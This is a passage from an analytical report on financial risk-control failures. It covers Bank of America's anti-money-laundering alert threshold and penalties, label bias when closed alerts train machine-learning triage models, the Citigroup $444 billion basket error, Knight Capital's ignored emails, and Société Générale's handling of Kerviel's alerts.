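The timing of a model change only weakly indicates whether it was justified, because a breach often prompts people to examine the model. The quality of the evidence for the change is a better guide. SVB could have split its deposit accounts by age and customer type, estimated how long each group stayed in earlier years, and checked whether the estimates predicted the following year's withdrawals. If it had too little history to do that, it had no sound basis for assuming a longer deposit life. It could then have kept the old assumption or shown the board results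 under both assumptions.

A flaw in a scenario affects every client with a similar portfolio, so a genuine correction should apply to all of them. If the bank makes an exception for one client, it should be able to name a feature that makes that client safer. Credit Suisse named two, that the shares were easy to sell and that it could end the swaps on any day. It could have tested both by estimating how long a sale would take and asking whether it would really end the swaps.

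A firm that changes its risk measure usually needs to change the limit too. For the client with $700 million of margin and a $250 million scenario limit, the largest net position within the limit is about $3.2 billion under a 30% fall and $4.75 billion under a 20% fall. If the bank adopts the milder scenario and leaves the limit alone, it lets the client take a position 50% larger. Even a limit of zero would allow $3.5 billion, because the margin would cover the whole loss from a 20% fall. To keep the old maximum, the bank would have to cap the position size itself. A firm may have good reasons to accept a larger position, but it should make that decision openly.

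Reporting the old and new figures side by side for a few months makes it much harder for a firm to change a limit or model to avoid reducing its exposure. If SVB had done this from April 2022, every report would have shown how much of any improvement came from the change in its deposit assumption.

A firm's exposure during the dispute may be the most telling evidence of whether it honestly doubts its risk measure. A firm with honest doubts has reason to stop adding to the position until it knows how much risk it has. SVB was removing hedges when it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, and Credit Suisse let Archegos keep buying while it discounted one measure and softened another. Neither fact proves bad faith, since managers at both banks may have believed their explanations. But a model correction can justify a larger position only after someone has tested the correction.

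## How financial-crime alerts are closed without investigation

In payment monitoring, a single cut-off score can close thousands of alerts that nobody reads, whereas a trading limit covers one desk and its breaches go to people who know the positions. Bank of America used such a cut-off for years while its own tests showed that the cut-off was discarding cases the bank should have reported. In October 2026, the bank admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law. The US Treasury put the penalties at more than $1.21 billion.

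The systems involved followed fixed rules. Crowley and Priamursky (2026) say in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that it is unclear whether the bank also used AI.

### How a bank loses a true case

When a monitoring system raises an alert, a junior analyst or a program reviews it first and either closes or escalates it. An investigator then studies the customer's records for escalated alerts, and the bank decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

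Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers whose activity it ought to report, and loses some of them at every stage.

| Stage | Share of true cases kept | True cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Payments enter the monitoring system | 90% | 900 |
| The system raises an alert | 80% | 720 |
| The first review escalates it | 70% | 504 |
| The investigation leads to a SAR | 85% | 428 |

Each stage loses at most 30% of the true cases that reach it, but the losses compound, and the bank reports fewer than half of all true cases. The 76 cases lost in the investigation are the easiest to find later because each has a file with a written reason. The 100 customers whose payments never entered the system have no alert to check.

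UBS Financial Services, a US broker-dealer, did not monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires worth over $10 billion, according to the law firm Troutman. The broker-dealer had agreed in 2018 to fix its monitoring. In August 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, fined it $125 million, largely because it hadn't done so, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS*.

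### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

Bank of America dropped the most alerts at the first review, which it had left mostly to software. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), drawing on FinCEN's order, describes how the bank's system, Event Processor, gave each alert points and grouped the alerts by customer. The system opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Alerts in groups below that score generally didn't reach an investigator. Staff had set the threshold by judgment, and it stayed at 20 until December 2023.

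The points per alert mattered as much as the threshold. Some high-risk factors earned only one point, so it could take 20 such alerts to open a case. Merrill Lynch, the bank's brokerage arm, also relied on Event Processor, so the same scores determined what Merrill investigated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later fined Merrill $7.5 million over missed SARs (InvestmentNews, *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*). Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

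The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that Bank of America never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured between 2019 and 2023, according to Crowley and Priamursky. That share alone doesn't show a failure, since reviewers at large US banks closed roughly nine in ten alerts in 2017 without opening a case. Whether the bank failed depends on what the discarded alerts contained.

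When Bank of America tested groups that scored just below 20 points, 38% to 45% of them led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). At 13 large banks in 2017, 42% of the cases that reviewers chose to open led to one. Event Processor was therefore discarding groups that were about as likely to lead to a SAR as the cases people at other banks had selected for full investigation.

A bank can set its alert threshold better by checking what share of cases just below it deserve a report than by looking at the average share across all alerts. If 40% of the cases just below the threshold deserve a report, the bank should lower it until the next cases are barely worth an investigator's time. Even a bank where 96% of alerts are false could have its threshold far too high.

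### What investigating more would have cost

When Bank of America finally lowered the threshold, it expected investigations to double and estimated it would need about 750 more staff. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month. That would be about 21 a month for each added employee, or roughly one per working day.

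If each extra employee cost $150,000 a year, an investigation would cost about $590. With a 40% yield, each additional SAR would cost about $1,500, near the low end of the $300 to $18,000 that the US government's audit office found at 11 banks. The yield would fall as the bank went further below the old threshold, but even at 10% each SAR would cost about $5,900, which is still within that range.

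The total would still have been about $113 million a year on the same assumption. FinCEN found that management had focused on resources instead of fixing the system, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

Setting a threshold to fit the available staff also hides the need for more staff. If the software opens only as many cases as investigators can handle, no backlog builds up, and managers have little reason to ask for a larger budget. The shortage becomes visible only when someone tests the alerts that the software discarded.

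### A test repeated because of its result

Bank of America ran such tests, and its validation reports repeatedly criticised the points and the yields below the threshold. In 2021, the bank lowered the points on balance, which made it harder for a group to reach 20 points. Legal 500 reports that the bank framed the revision around "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of suspicious activity reports (SARs).

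The bank was bound to miss some true cases, because any threshold does. But for most of the period covered by FinCEN's order, it had no objective limit on how many it was willing to miss, so nobody could say when it was missing more than was permissible.

In 2023, the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The second test found that Event Processor was "working as intended". Repeating a test is reasonable if someone can identify a fault in the first one, but repeating it because the result was unwelcome has the same weakness as a trading desk choosing the most favourable of several checks.

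The bank's later findings support the first test. After lowering the threshold, it reviewed past activity and found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 SARs. These would have covered almost $4 billion, averaging about $450,000 each.

Most of the discarded alerts never reached a person, so nobody overruled them individually. The bank's staff made the important decision when they read the test results and left the scoring in place. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC concluded the bank had known for years that it was failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity. This failure is more serious than misjudging one customer, because the bank repeated the mistake on a new set of alerts every month it delayed.

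The OCC also found that the officer responsible for Bank Secrecy Act compliance and that officer's staff did not have enough skill and expertise. The bank's auditors had missed long-standing problems in the compliance programme that government examiners later found.

### The backlog after the threshold came down

A lower threshold helps only if someone investigates the additional cases. In 2024, Bank of America had a backlog of 200,000 automated alerts with no assigned investigator, according to Crowley and Priamursky. The timing makes a connection to the new threshold likely, though they don't attribute the backlog to it.

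The 750 extra staff, at 16,000 investigations a month, would need more than a year to clear 200,000 alerts if each required its own investigation. The flagged customers could keep moving money during that time. Grouping alerts by customer would shorten the work, though new alerts would add to it.

In its December 2024 order against the bank, the OCC criticised the thresholds for opening cases and the resources for investigating them. More than a year later, the bank was still failing to escalate some potentially suspicious activity. It had fixed the threshold without having enough investigators, which moved part of the problem from opening cases to investigating them.

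For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and law-enforcement inquiries prompted more than one-third of the bank's investigations. Such a high share suggests that the bank's own system is missing a lot of suspicious activity. It also means that some investigations start only after the police or another bank has noticed the customer.

### More than a hundred cases on one customer

Investigators' work didn't always lead to action either. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders, worth over $660 million in total, in groups that FinCEN considered suspicious. Event Processor had only limited coverage of deposits of this kind.

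In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing one of these customers' accounts. They cited more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases and said the bank could not understand where the customer's money came from. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling the customer "a large and valued client". In March 2023, the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk and kept the customer.

People who knew about the warnings and had authority over the account made this decision, so it is more like the limit disputes at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse than the discarded alerts. It is less certain how many of the 100 cases began with an automated alert, because many of the bank's investigations began with outside inquiries.

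The bank could have been justified in keeping the customer, because FinCEN accepts closer monitoring or restrictions on particular products as alternatives to closing an account. The case against the bank is that its alternative achieved little. The suspicious deposits continued for two more years, and the risks persisted after staff had escalated them to the head of the business line.

### The penalties and the bank's reply

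FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion for violations between January 2018 and July 2025. It counted a $750 million penalty from the OCC towards that total, leaving $450 million for the Treasury (Mundo Now, *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures*, 2026). The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, for 475 apparent violations.

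The bank did not contest the main findings. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026), it said "we are responsible for getting it right". It added that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, and made good progress on the work regulators required.

A bank can spend heavily on compliance and still commit violations. It may have thousands of compliance employees and still be 750 short, and software doesn't help much if its scores are wrong. Because the bank settled, no court tested the agencies' account of who decided what. But the admission and the bank's own review of past activity make the central finding hard to doubt.

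The penalty may still be a weak deterrent. If the bank saved $600 million by investigating too little, it would come out ahead on average if the chance of a $1.2 billion penalty was below 50%, ignoring the cost of repairs and the damage to its reputation. The OCC has recently punished other banks for similar failures, including American Express's bank, which it fined $350 million in the same month, partly for late SARs, according to *OCC Fines Bank of America $750M and American Express $350M in October* (2026).

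### How one clearance becomes a standing rule

Bank of America also reused analysts' decisions. Crowley and Priamursky report that its system automatically released a payment if the alert matched criteria that an analyst had already cleared as a false positive. The system was probably part of the bank's sanctions screening, which checks names against official lists and holds suspicious payments before they leave the bank.

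Reusing a clearance can make sense. If a customer pays rent every month to a landlord who shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, an analyst gains nothing by checking the landlord's date of birth each time. But if the analyst clears the landlord by mistake, every later payment can go through without a check.

Suppose a person who really is on the list is due to receive 50 payments, and an analyst has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing any one of them. If analysts check each payment independently and the bank blocks the person once one of them spots the match, an average of 0.11 payments will get through. If the system reuses the first decision, there is a 10% chance that all 50 will get through, for an average of five. Reusing the decision therefore lets through 45 times as many prohibited payments on average, even though the analysts are equally accurate.

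In practice, repeated checks aren't independent, because an analyst who sees that a colleague cleared the same name last month is likely to clear it too. Their advantage over a standing rule is therefore smaller than 45 to one. It could almost disappear if analysts copy the previous decision, since the bank would then be paying them to apply what is effectively the same rule.

A correct clearance can become wrong if an official list gains new names or details, or if a company changes owners after an analyst clears it. The stored decision then releases payments based on outdated facts. OFAC traced some of the 475 apparent violations to late updates of the bank's lists and some to poorly calibrated alerts. It isn't clear how many involved a reused clearance.

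Exemptions can have the same effect before an analyst sees anything. For some exempt customers, the bank set certain risk factors to zero, so behaviour that would have raised another customer's risk score did not raise theirs. Even if it is sensible to exempt a customer from one reporting duty, the exemption is not evidence that the customer's other activity is harmless.

### When closed alerts train a model

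If a bank replaces such rules with a machine-learning model trained on closed alerts, past dismissals can affect a wider range of new alerts. The model applies what it learned to any alert that looks similar, while a stored clearance applies only to alerts that match its criteria.

Suppose developers train a model to predict which alerts will lead to a SAR, and reviewers never report an innocent customer. For any type of alert, the model learns

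P(reported) = P(real) × P(reviewer recognises it | real)

The bank needs the first probability on the right, but it records only the product. If reviewers recognise half the real cases of every type, every score is half what it should be. The model still ranks the types correctly, and the bank can compensate by lowering the cut-off. But the ranking can go wrong when reviewers are much better at recognising some types than others.

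At a hypothetical bank, 1,000 alerts concern cash and 1,000 concern trade payments, with 100 real cases in each group. Reviewers recognise 80 of the cash cases but only 20 of the trade cases, which are harder to understand. A model that learns perfectly from their decisions gives cash alerts a score of 8% and trade alerts a score of 2%. If the bank automatically closes anything below 3%, it closes every trade alert.

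If a bank automatically closes 1,000 alerts that include 100 real cases, and reviewers would have caught only 20 of those cases, the bank's records will count only 20 missed suspicious activity reports (SARs). Automatic closure therefore looks 98% accurate, even though it misses all 100 real cases. Collecting ten times as much data would not help, because the new labels would contain the same mistakes. The model would still estimate that 2% of alerts are suspicious, which is too low, and would do so with more certainty.

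The next version of the model can be worse. If the bank records the automatic closures as false positives, the next model will be trained to treat trade alerts as having no chance of leading to a SAR. If developers leave those closures out, the model will have no recent trade alerts to train on. The bank will not discover the error from its own records in either case. Lenders face a similar problem with borrowers they refuse.

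Event Processor's old records would have been poor training data for a new model. Before December 2023, groups with fewer than 20 points rarely reached an investigator. If a developer had labelled all of them harmless, the model would have repeated the old rules' main mistake and ignored them, even though about 40% of the groups just below the threshold deserved a SAR. The groups that the bank's testers investigated, and the SARs it later found to be missing, would have been much more useful examples.

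Banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops already used reviewers' feedback to improve their AI systems, so a bank could plausibly train a model this way, though there is no indication that Bank of America did. The amount of harm depends partly on whether anyone has checked a sample of the closed alerts.

Developers can partly check a bank's model by using investigations prompted by outsiders. A subpoena arrives whether or not the model gave the customer a high score, so developers can see how the model scored customers who later turned out to deserve a report. Low scores for these customers are strong evidence that the model is missing real cases. High scores are only mildly reassuring, because this check is biased towards crimes that the authorities already know how to find.

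### Systems that close or rank alerts

Regulators have objected to the automated closing of alerts at a smaller bank. In May 2026, the OCC (2026) announced a consent order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The law firm Willkie (2026) reports that the bank's triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that a person should have reviewed further. Willkie doesn't identify the system as AI.

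The high percentage alone doesn't show how many alerts were wrongly closed. Suppose 400 of 10,000 alerts deserve a suspicious activity report. A system that closed 90% of alerts at random would close about 360 of those 400. A system that closed just as many alerts but was better at separating good customers from bad might close only 20 of them. Because both have the same closing rate, a reviewer would have to examine the closed alerts to find the difference.

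The bank's growth may have been part of the problem. Its size and payment activity, including cross-border activity, had increased significantly since 2020, and the OCC found that its controls hadn't kept up. A triage system tuned to a small bank's customers could close a reasonable share of alerts at first and too many a few years later, even if its code never changed. The OCC also found that the bank's independent testing was weak, which would have made it hard to notice that too many alerts were being closed.

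Machine learning for sorting alerts should be compared with the method a bank already uses, which may be much worse than an attentive investigator. An experimental model at the Norwegian bank DNB found 80% of suspicious cases. A bank would be wrong to reject a system like that in favour of a threshold if 40% of the cases just below the threshold are suspicious. But the 80% is only as reliable as the labels used to measure it. If investigators had never recognised some kinds of crime, the test would not count those cases as missed.

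Ranking alerts leaves the low-scoring ones in the queue, which is safer than closing them only if staff eventually investigate them. If 1,000 alerts arrive each week and staff investigate the 800 with the highest scores, 10,400 will be waiting after a year. Unless the bank hires more people or receives fewer alerts, staff will never look at most of them. These alerts also stay open, so a manager who checks only closed alerts won't find the ones that were scored too low.

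## Trading warnings that staff click past, explain away or never read

A payment alert can wait in a queue for months, but staff may have only seconds to act on a warning about a trading order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader clicked past hundreds of warnings and accidentally began selling shares. In August 2012, staff at the broker Knight Capital did not act on 97 automated emails that pointed to a software fault, which then cost the firm more than $460 million. Société Générale, a French bank, lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 after its control staff repeatedly accepted one trader's explanations for warnings. The warnings in these cases came from fixed thresholds, error messages and accounting checks, not machine learning.

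### Soft and hard blocks

A *pre-trade control* compares an order's size or price with a threshold before the order leaves the firm. When an order exceeds a *soft block*, the trader sees a warning and can click past it. A *hard block* stops the order, and the trader can't override it.

On Citigroup's London desk, an order for more than 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume set off a soft block, a warning that the trader could click past. Orders sent straight to the market also faced a hard block at 95% of that volume, which stopped them from going through.

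A hard block has to be set above the largest order a trader might intend to place, so smaller mistakes get through. A soft block can be set much lower, where it catches more mistakes but also interrupts more good orders. The soft block helps only if the trader takes in the message before clicking, which depends on how the firm words the warning, lays it out and labels the buttons.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

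Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup case. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest account of the morning, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of the bank's warning system.

The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

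The trader did check the size, but looked at a field that was wrong that morning. The field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader intended. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Reading the whole list would have taken about 24 minutes at two seconds a line. The system didn't require the trader, who clicked "Override soft warnings", to scroll.

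The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed about $196 billion of orders left, and the trader clicked "OK". Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another seven orders and began selling the remaining $189 billion in small pieces, on a schedule meant to last all day.

Further controls suspended 242 orders while they were being filled, but nobody told the trader. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering staff were calling other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why European markets were falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours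 later.

The trader found the mistake while checking something else. At 09:07, the desk's risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares, the opposite of what the trader expected. The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, about 14 minutes after sending it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen just over 4%. The bank lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total, after discounts for settling.

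### What was wrong with the pop-up

Citigroup had a soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, and the order triggered it. This should have been the most useful warning on the list, but it was the least informative. Because the data feed was down, the system showed only a message that it couldn't find the basket's value. The message was also at the bottom of the 711 lines, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

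The hundreds of warnings were strong evidence of a typing error. A $58 million basket can't exceed a $100 million limit, and no stock in it could exceed the $50 million limit on single orders unless that stock made up more than 86% of the basket. A single line comparing the basket's total value with the desk's usual orders would have shown this much more clearly than a list of individual breaches.

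The buttons also limited the trader to cancelling the whole basket or overriding every soft warning at once. Overriding them let the basket go ahead without the 58 stocks that the hard blocks had removed, so it no longer matched the index the trader was trying to copy. It would have been the wrong basket even if the trader had wanted one that large. A safer system would hold the entire basket when any part of it hits a hard block.

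A firm can also make careless clicking less dangerous. If a warning box preselects "Cancel" instead of "OK", a trader who presses Enter out of habit loses a few seconds rather than sending the order. For very large orders, the system could ask the trader to retype the intended dollar value and compare it with its own figure. At Citigroup, it would have compared the intended $58 million with $444 billion. The box would have to hide the system's figure until the trader had typed one, or traders would learn to copy it.

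A Citigroup internal audit had already found in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in this order system were appropriate. Three months later, another trader on the same kind of desk closed a warning in the same pop-up and sent out a basket with the wrong price limits, causing a minor loss. The trader said the warning appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits, so the cry-wolf effect may have contributed.

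The 2022 trader's click was an override, but it involved hardly any judgment about the risk. If the firm had reviewed overrides regularly, it could have identified the warnings that traders dismissed within a second or two and removed them or made them harder to dismiss.

### The missing hard block

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such block. Both regulators concluded that one would have stopped the whole order. Their conclusion assumes that the hard block could have calculated the total, which the soft block failed to do that morning. The system could evidently add up the remaining orders, since the final confirmation box showed their total. A firm should still decide in advance what a hard block does when data are missing, and the safe choice is to stop the order.

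Citigroup had also neglected another control, which made the algorithm suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far after an order arrived. The bank had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and then didn't review it for two years. The FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

Within two weeks of the incident, the bank introduced a $4 billion hard block on London baskets and returned the price threshold to 5%. It also cut the hard limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. These changes would stop a repeat of the same error. But $4 billion is still 69 times the size of the basket the trader meant to sell. Someone who typed $580 million instead of $58 million would probably face only soft blocks, so the bank still relies on traders to read the pop-up.

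There is little recent public evidence on how other firms design these warnings. In August 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to the firms it regulates about the industry's lack of progress on trading controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. That suggests Citigroup wasn't alone, but it doesn't show how many firms had a similar pop-up, or have one now.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

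Knight Capital's staff received warnings by email but didn't regard them as warnings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a software update in the firm's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

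The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, so if anything activated the function on that server, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

On 1 August 2012, some of Knight's customers sent orders for pre-market trading. In response, an internal system began emailing a group of staff at about 8:01 a.m. The emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

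The wording wouldn't have helped anyone who opened one of the alerts. A reader could easily take "disabled" to mean that something had been safely switched off. Only someone who knew that Power Peg was a retired function, and that no current order should reach it, could have seen the danger. An effective alert would have stated that live orders were reaching old code and included the server's name and whom to call.

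When the market opened, the router tried to fill 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Its losses averaged about $10 million a minute.

Staff also didn't use the emails to diagnose the fault once trading had begun. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This left the old function active on those servers too and made the problem worse. The emails named Power Peg, so they might have pointed staff to the old code.

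Knight's senior staff could see that something was wrong when, at the open, a large position built up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an automatic alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Exceeding the limit didn't stop the router either. Knight had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the router stayed connected while technicians looked for the cause.

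The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by including the emails in its system monitoring or by simply double-checking the update. Monitoring such emails is hard because a trading firm's computers may produce far more error messages than anyone can read. An easier approach is to alert someone when a type of message appears for the first time in months. A burst of errors about a function unused for nine years would probably have triggered such an alert.

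Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Staff generally did not read the emails, so the case was a failure to deliver warnings rather than an override.

### Kerviel's alerts at Société Générale

Staff at Société Générale did read the alerts about Jérôme Kerviel and asked him to explain them. Kerviel was supposed to take very little market risk, but he made huge bets on share indices and hid them by entering fake trades in the opposite direction. If he bought €1 billion of index futures and recorded a fake sale of €1 billion, the bank's systems showed a net position of zero. His desk had a net limit of €125 million, but by 18 January 2008 his real position was €49 billion.

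*Mission Green* (2008), the report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, identified 947 fictitious trades of this kind and 115 pairs of fictitious trades that hid profits. Kerviel favoured trades with start dates well in the future, because the bank didn't confirm those with the other party until a few days before they started. He cancelled them before confirmation was due and entered new ones.

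The invented trades still caused discrepancies and excesses that the bank's checks detected. According to Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, the bank's monitors raised 93 alerts. When staff asked about an anomaly, Kerviel typically gave an explanation and cancelled or changed the trade. At least seven times, he supported his story with a forged email.

Cancelling the trade removed the discrepancy, which was what the reviewer's procedure required. In an earlier version of the findings, published with Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), the inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow procedures. But the staff didn't routinely check further than the procedures required, and they didn't tell their superiors about anomalies, even very large ones, unless a procedure specifically required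 it.

In November 2007, the derivatives exchange Eurex also questioned the bank about Kerviel's trading. His answers contradicted Eurex's account of the direction of his positions, but his manager and another department accepted them without checking. The exchange's records could have shown who was right.

Some answers also appeared more independent than they were. Control staff often questioned Kerviel's trading assistant, who worked for a separate division and was supposed to provide a first check on him. In July 2007, the assistant passed on Kerviel's explanation of a discrepancy unchanged. In February 2008, the inspectors found no sign of collusion, but by May they suspected the assistant of helping Kerviel. They could not question the assistant and left the matter to the courts.

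### Why nobody joined the alerts together

Kerviel used several types of fictitious trade, which meant he had to deal with the same person less often. The bank's operations department divided its work by product, so different staff handled different anomalies. To each of them, he looked like a trader who made an occasional mistake and quickly corrected it.

A rough calculation shows how dividing alerts among teams can hide a fraudulent trader. Suppose an honest trader causes an average of six alerts a quarter, spread evenly across six teams, while a fraudulent one causes 18. Each team sees three alerts about the fraudulent trader instead of the usual one. If alerts arise independently, an honest trader has an 8% chance of causing three or more for a given team in a quarter. A team watching 100 honest traders will therefore see about eight such cases every quarter and have little reason to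 worry about one more. But an honest trader has a less than one in 10,000 chance of causing 18 or more across all six teams in a quarter. Among 100 honest traders, that would happen about once in 40 years.

To count alerts by trader, a bank must record who caused each one and give someone the job of adding them up. It should also allow for how much each person trades, since a busy trader will make more honest mistakes. A high count after that adjustment is a reason to check the trader's next explanation with the other party to the trade, but it doesn't prove fraud.

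Kerviel's managers also had separate pieces of evidence. Among his superiors, only his direct manager knew about the letters from Eurex. A more senior manager heard about two unusually large cash borrowings of €500 million each. Kerviel declared €25 million of profit in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors calculated that his genuine trading of that kind earned about €3 million. None of his superiors ordered a detailed examination.

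Supervision weakened when Kerviel had no direct manager between January and April 2007, as he began to build his largest positions. The replacement manager had no specific knowledge of trading. According to Risk.net's *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, PwC's review found that the bank's support and control functions lacked the resources to keep up with the growth in trading.

Another routine check, on how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners defaulted, finally exposed the fraud. Closing Kerviel's positions cost €6.4 billion, but the net loss was €4.9 billion because his hidden bets had made €1.5 billion the year before. Société Générale investigated itself and had an interest in presenting the fraud as hard to detect, but its findings are still fairly damaging. It found that its control system had worked almost exactly as written and had missed a €49 billion position.

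### Which remedy fits which failure

A hard block on total exposure would have stopped Citigroup's basket and could have cut Knight's losses sharply. A block based on net positions would not have stopped Kerviel, because his fictitious trades kept those small. A limit on gross positions, which adds purchases and sales together, would have worked better, but Société Générale had no check on gross positions. A real purchase of €1 billion and a fictitious sale of €1 billion make a net position of zero but a gross position of €2 billion.

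Clearer wording might have helped at Citigroup and Knight, but Société Générale's staff understood their alerts and relied too much on the trader's explanations. Requiring staff to read every message could backfire, since a trader faced with 711 lines will learn to scroll through them quickly without reading them.

The time available also limits what a person can do. The Citigroup trader was trying to hedge a client's trade in a moving market, so the system had to stop an absurd order. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and when the market opened, which might have been enough to find the faulty server or keep the router switched off. Société Générale had about ten months after Kerviel's positions became very large, and could have checked his explanations with Eurex or his supposed counterparties at any point.

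## Why risk officers give way

Société Générale's control staff had about ten months to check Jérôme Kerviel's explanations with outsiders but didn't, which suggests that lack of time is not the only reason people fail to object. Objecting may hurt their pay or career, they may lack the authority to insist, they may trust a model too much or too little, or they may fear being wrong. Researchers have tested the effect of pay in randomised experiments. The evidence on the other causes is weaker because it comes mostly from inquiries into disasters.

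### Pay and career

Suppose a trading position earns a bank $10 million a year but has a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a risk officer who closes the position saves the bank $10 million a year on average. But there is a 90% chance that the loss would not occur within five years. In that case the officer will appear to have cost the bank $50 million, and the traders can use market prices to show what the position would have earned. An officer who leaves the position open has the same 90% chance of getting through those five years with a clean record and better relations with colleagues.

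In *Incentives and culture in risk compliance*, Sheedy, Zhang and Tam (2019) tested how pay affects compliance with risk limits among 269 finance professionals. Participants had an hour to make up to 60 investment decisions, each requiring simple analysis with a calculator, according to The Conversation. They had a limit on how much any transaction could lose. Twenty of the 60 transactions broke that limit, PFL Research's *Profit-first culture study* reports, and participants knew the researchers would check 20% of transactions and penalise breaches.

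Some participants earned cash based on their profits, minus any penalties, while others received a fixed payment. The researchers also gave some participants a description of their workplace. In the profit-focused version, the manager rarely mentioned the risk policy, top performers went unpunished for breaking it, and risk managers had low status. In the risk-focused version, managers and colleagues put risk management first.

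In one experiment, fixed pay raised the share of people who complied by as much as 25.1 percentage points compared with profit-linked pay, and participants completed just as much work. A risk-focused workplace raised compliance by 16.3 points compared with a profit-focused one. No group had both fixed pay and a risk-focused workplace, so the experiment can't show whether such a workplace still helps once a firm has removed profit-linked pay.

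Infrequent checks explain part of the temptation to break the limit. If a firm checks one transaction in five and lets traders keep the profit from a breach, a fine deters a purely self-interested trader only if it exceeds five times that profit. But some participants on fixed pay, who had nothing to gain, also broke the limit. Human error may account for some of those breaches.

Many firms keep bonuses but attach compliance conditions to them. *Scorecards, Rankings and Gateways*, an experiment with 318 finance professionals, tested two such schemes. A balanced scorecard bases the bonus on several measures of performance instead of profit alone, and a compliance gateway withholds the bonus from staff who fail a compliance test. Both led to significantly worse compliance than fixed pay. Imperfect monitoring in the experiment may explain why the conditions didn't work better, since a gateway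 has little effect on someone who expects to break the rules unnoticed.

The participants in Sheedy and colleagues' experiment decided whether to invest, so they were more like traders and lenders than the risk officers who oversee them. Their limit was also clear, whereas a real risk officer often has to enforce a figure that the desk disputes. A risk officer whose bonus depends on the firm's profits probably feels a weaker version of the same temptation, but the experiment didn't test that.

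The evidence on culture is mixed as well. Cohn and his co-researchers reminded employees at several banks of their profession and then gave them an investment task with real money. The reminder made them take significantly less risk, which is evidence against the idea that banking culture in general encourages recklessness. This is compatible with Sheedy's result, because Sheedy's participants read about a particular manager who ignored the risk policy, and one such manager may do harm even if most bankers see their profession as a careful one. Cohn's task also measured appetite for risk, not willingness to break a rule.

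### Authority

A risk officer with no bonus at stake can still lose the argument if the person whose risk is in question has the final say. At Bank of America, for example, compliance staff wanted to close a customer's account, but the bank kept the customer. Weak authority explains less at JPMorgan, where the head of market risk himself dismissed the $6.3 billion figure. He might have done the same in an independent department. Formal independence doesn't guarantee an objection, since Credit Suisse's credit-risk department agreed to the milder scenario even though it was independent of the business that served Archegos.

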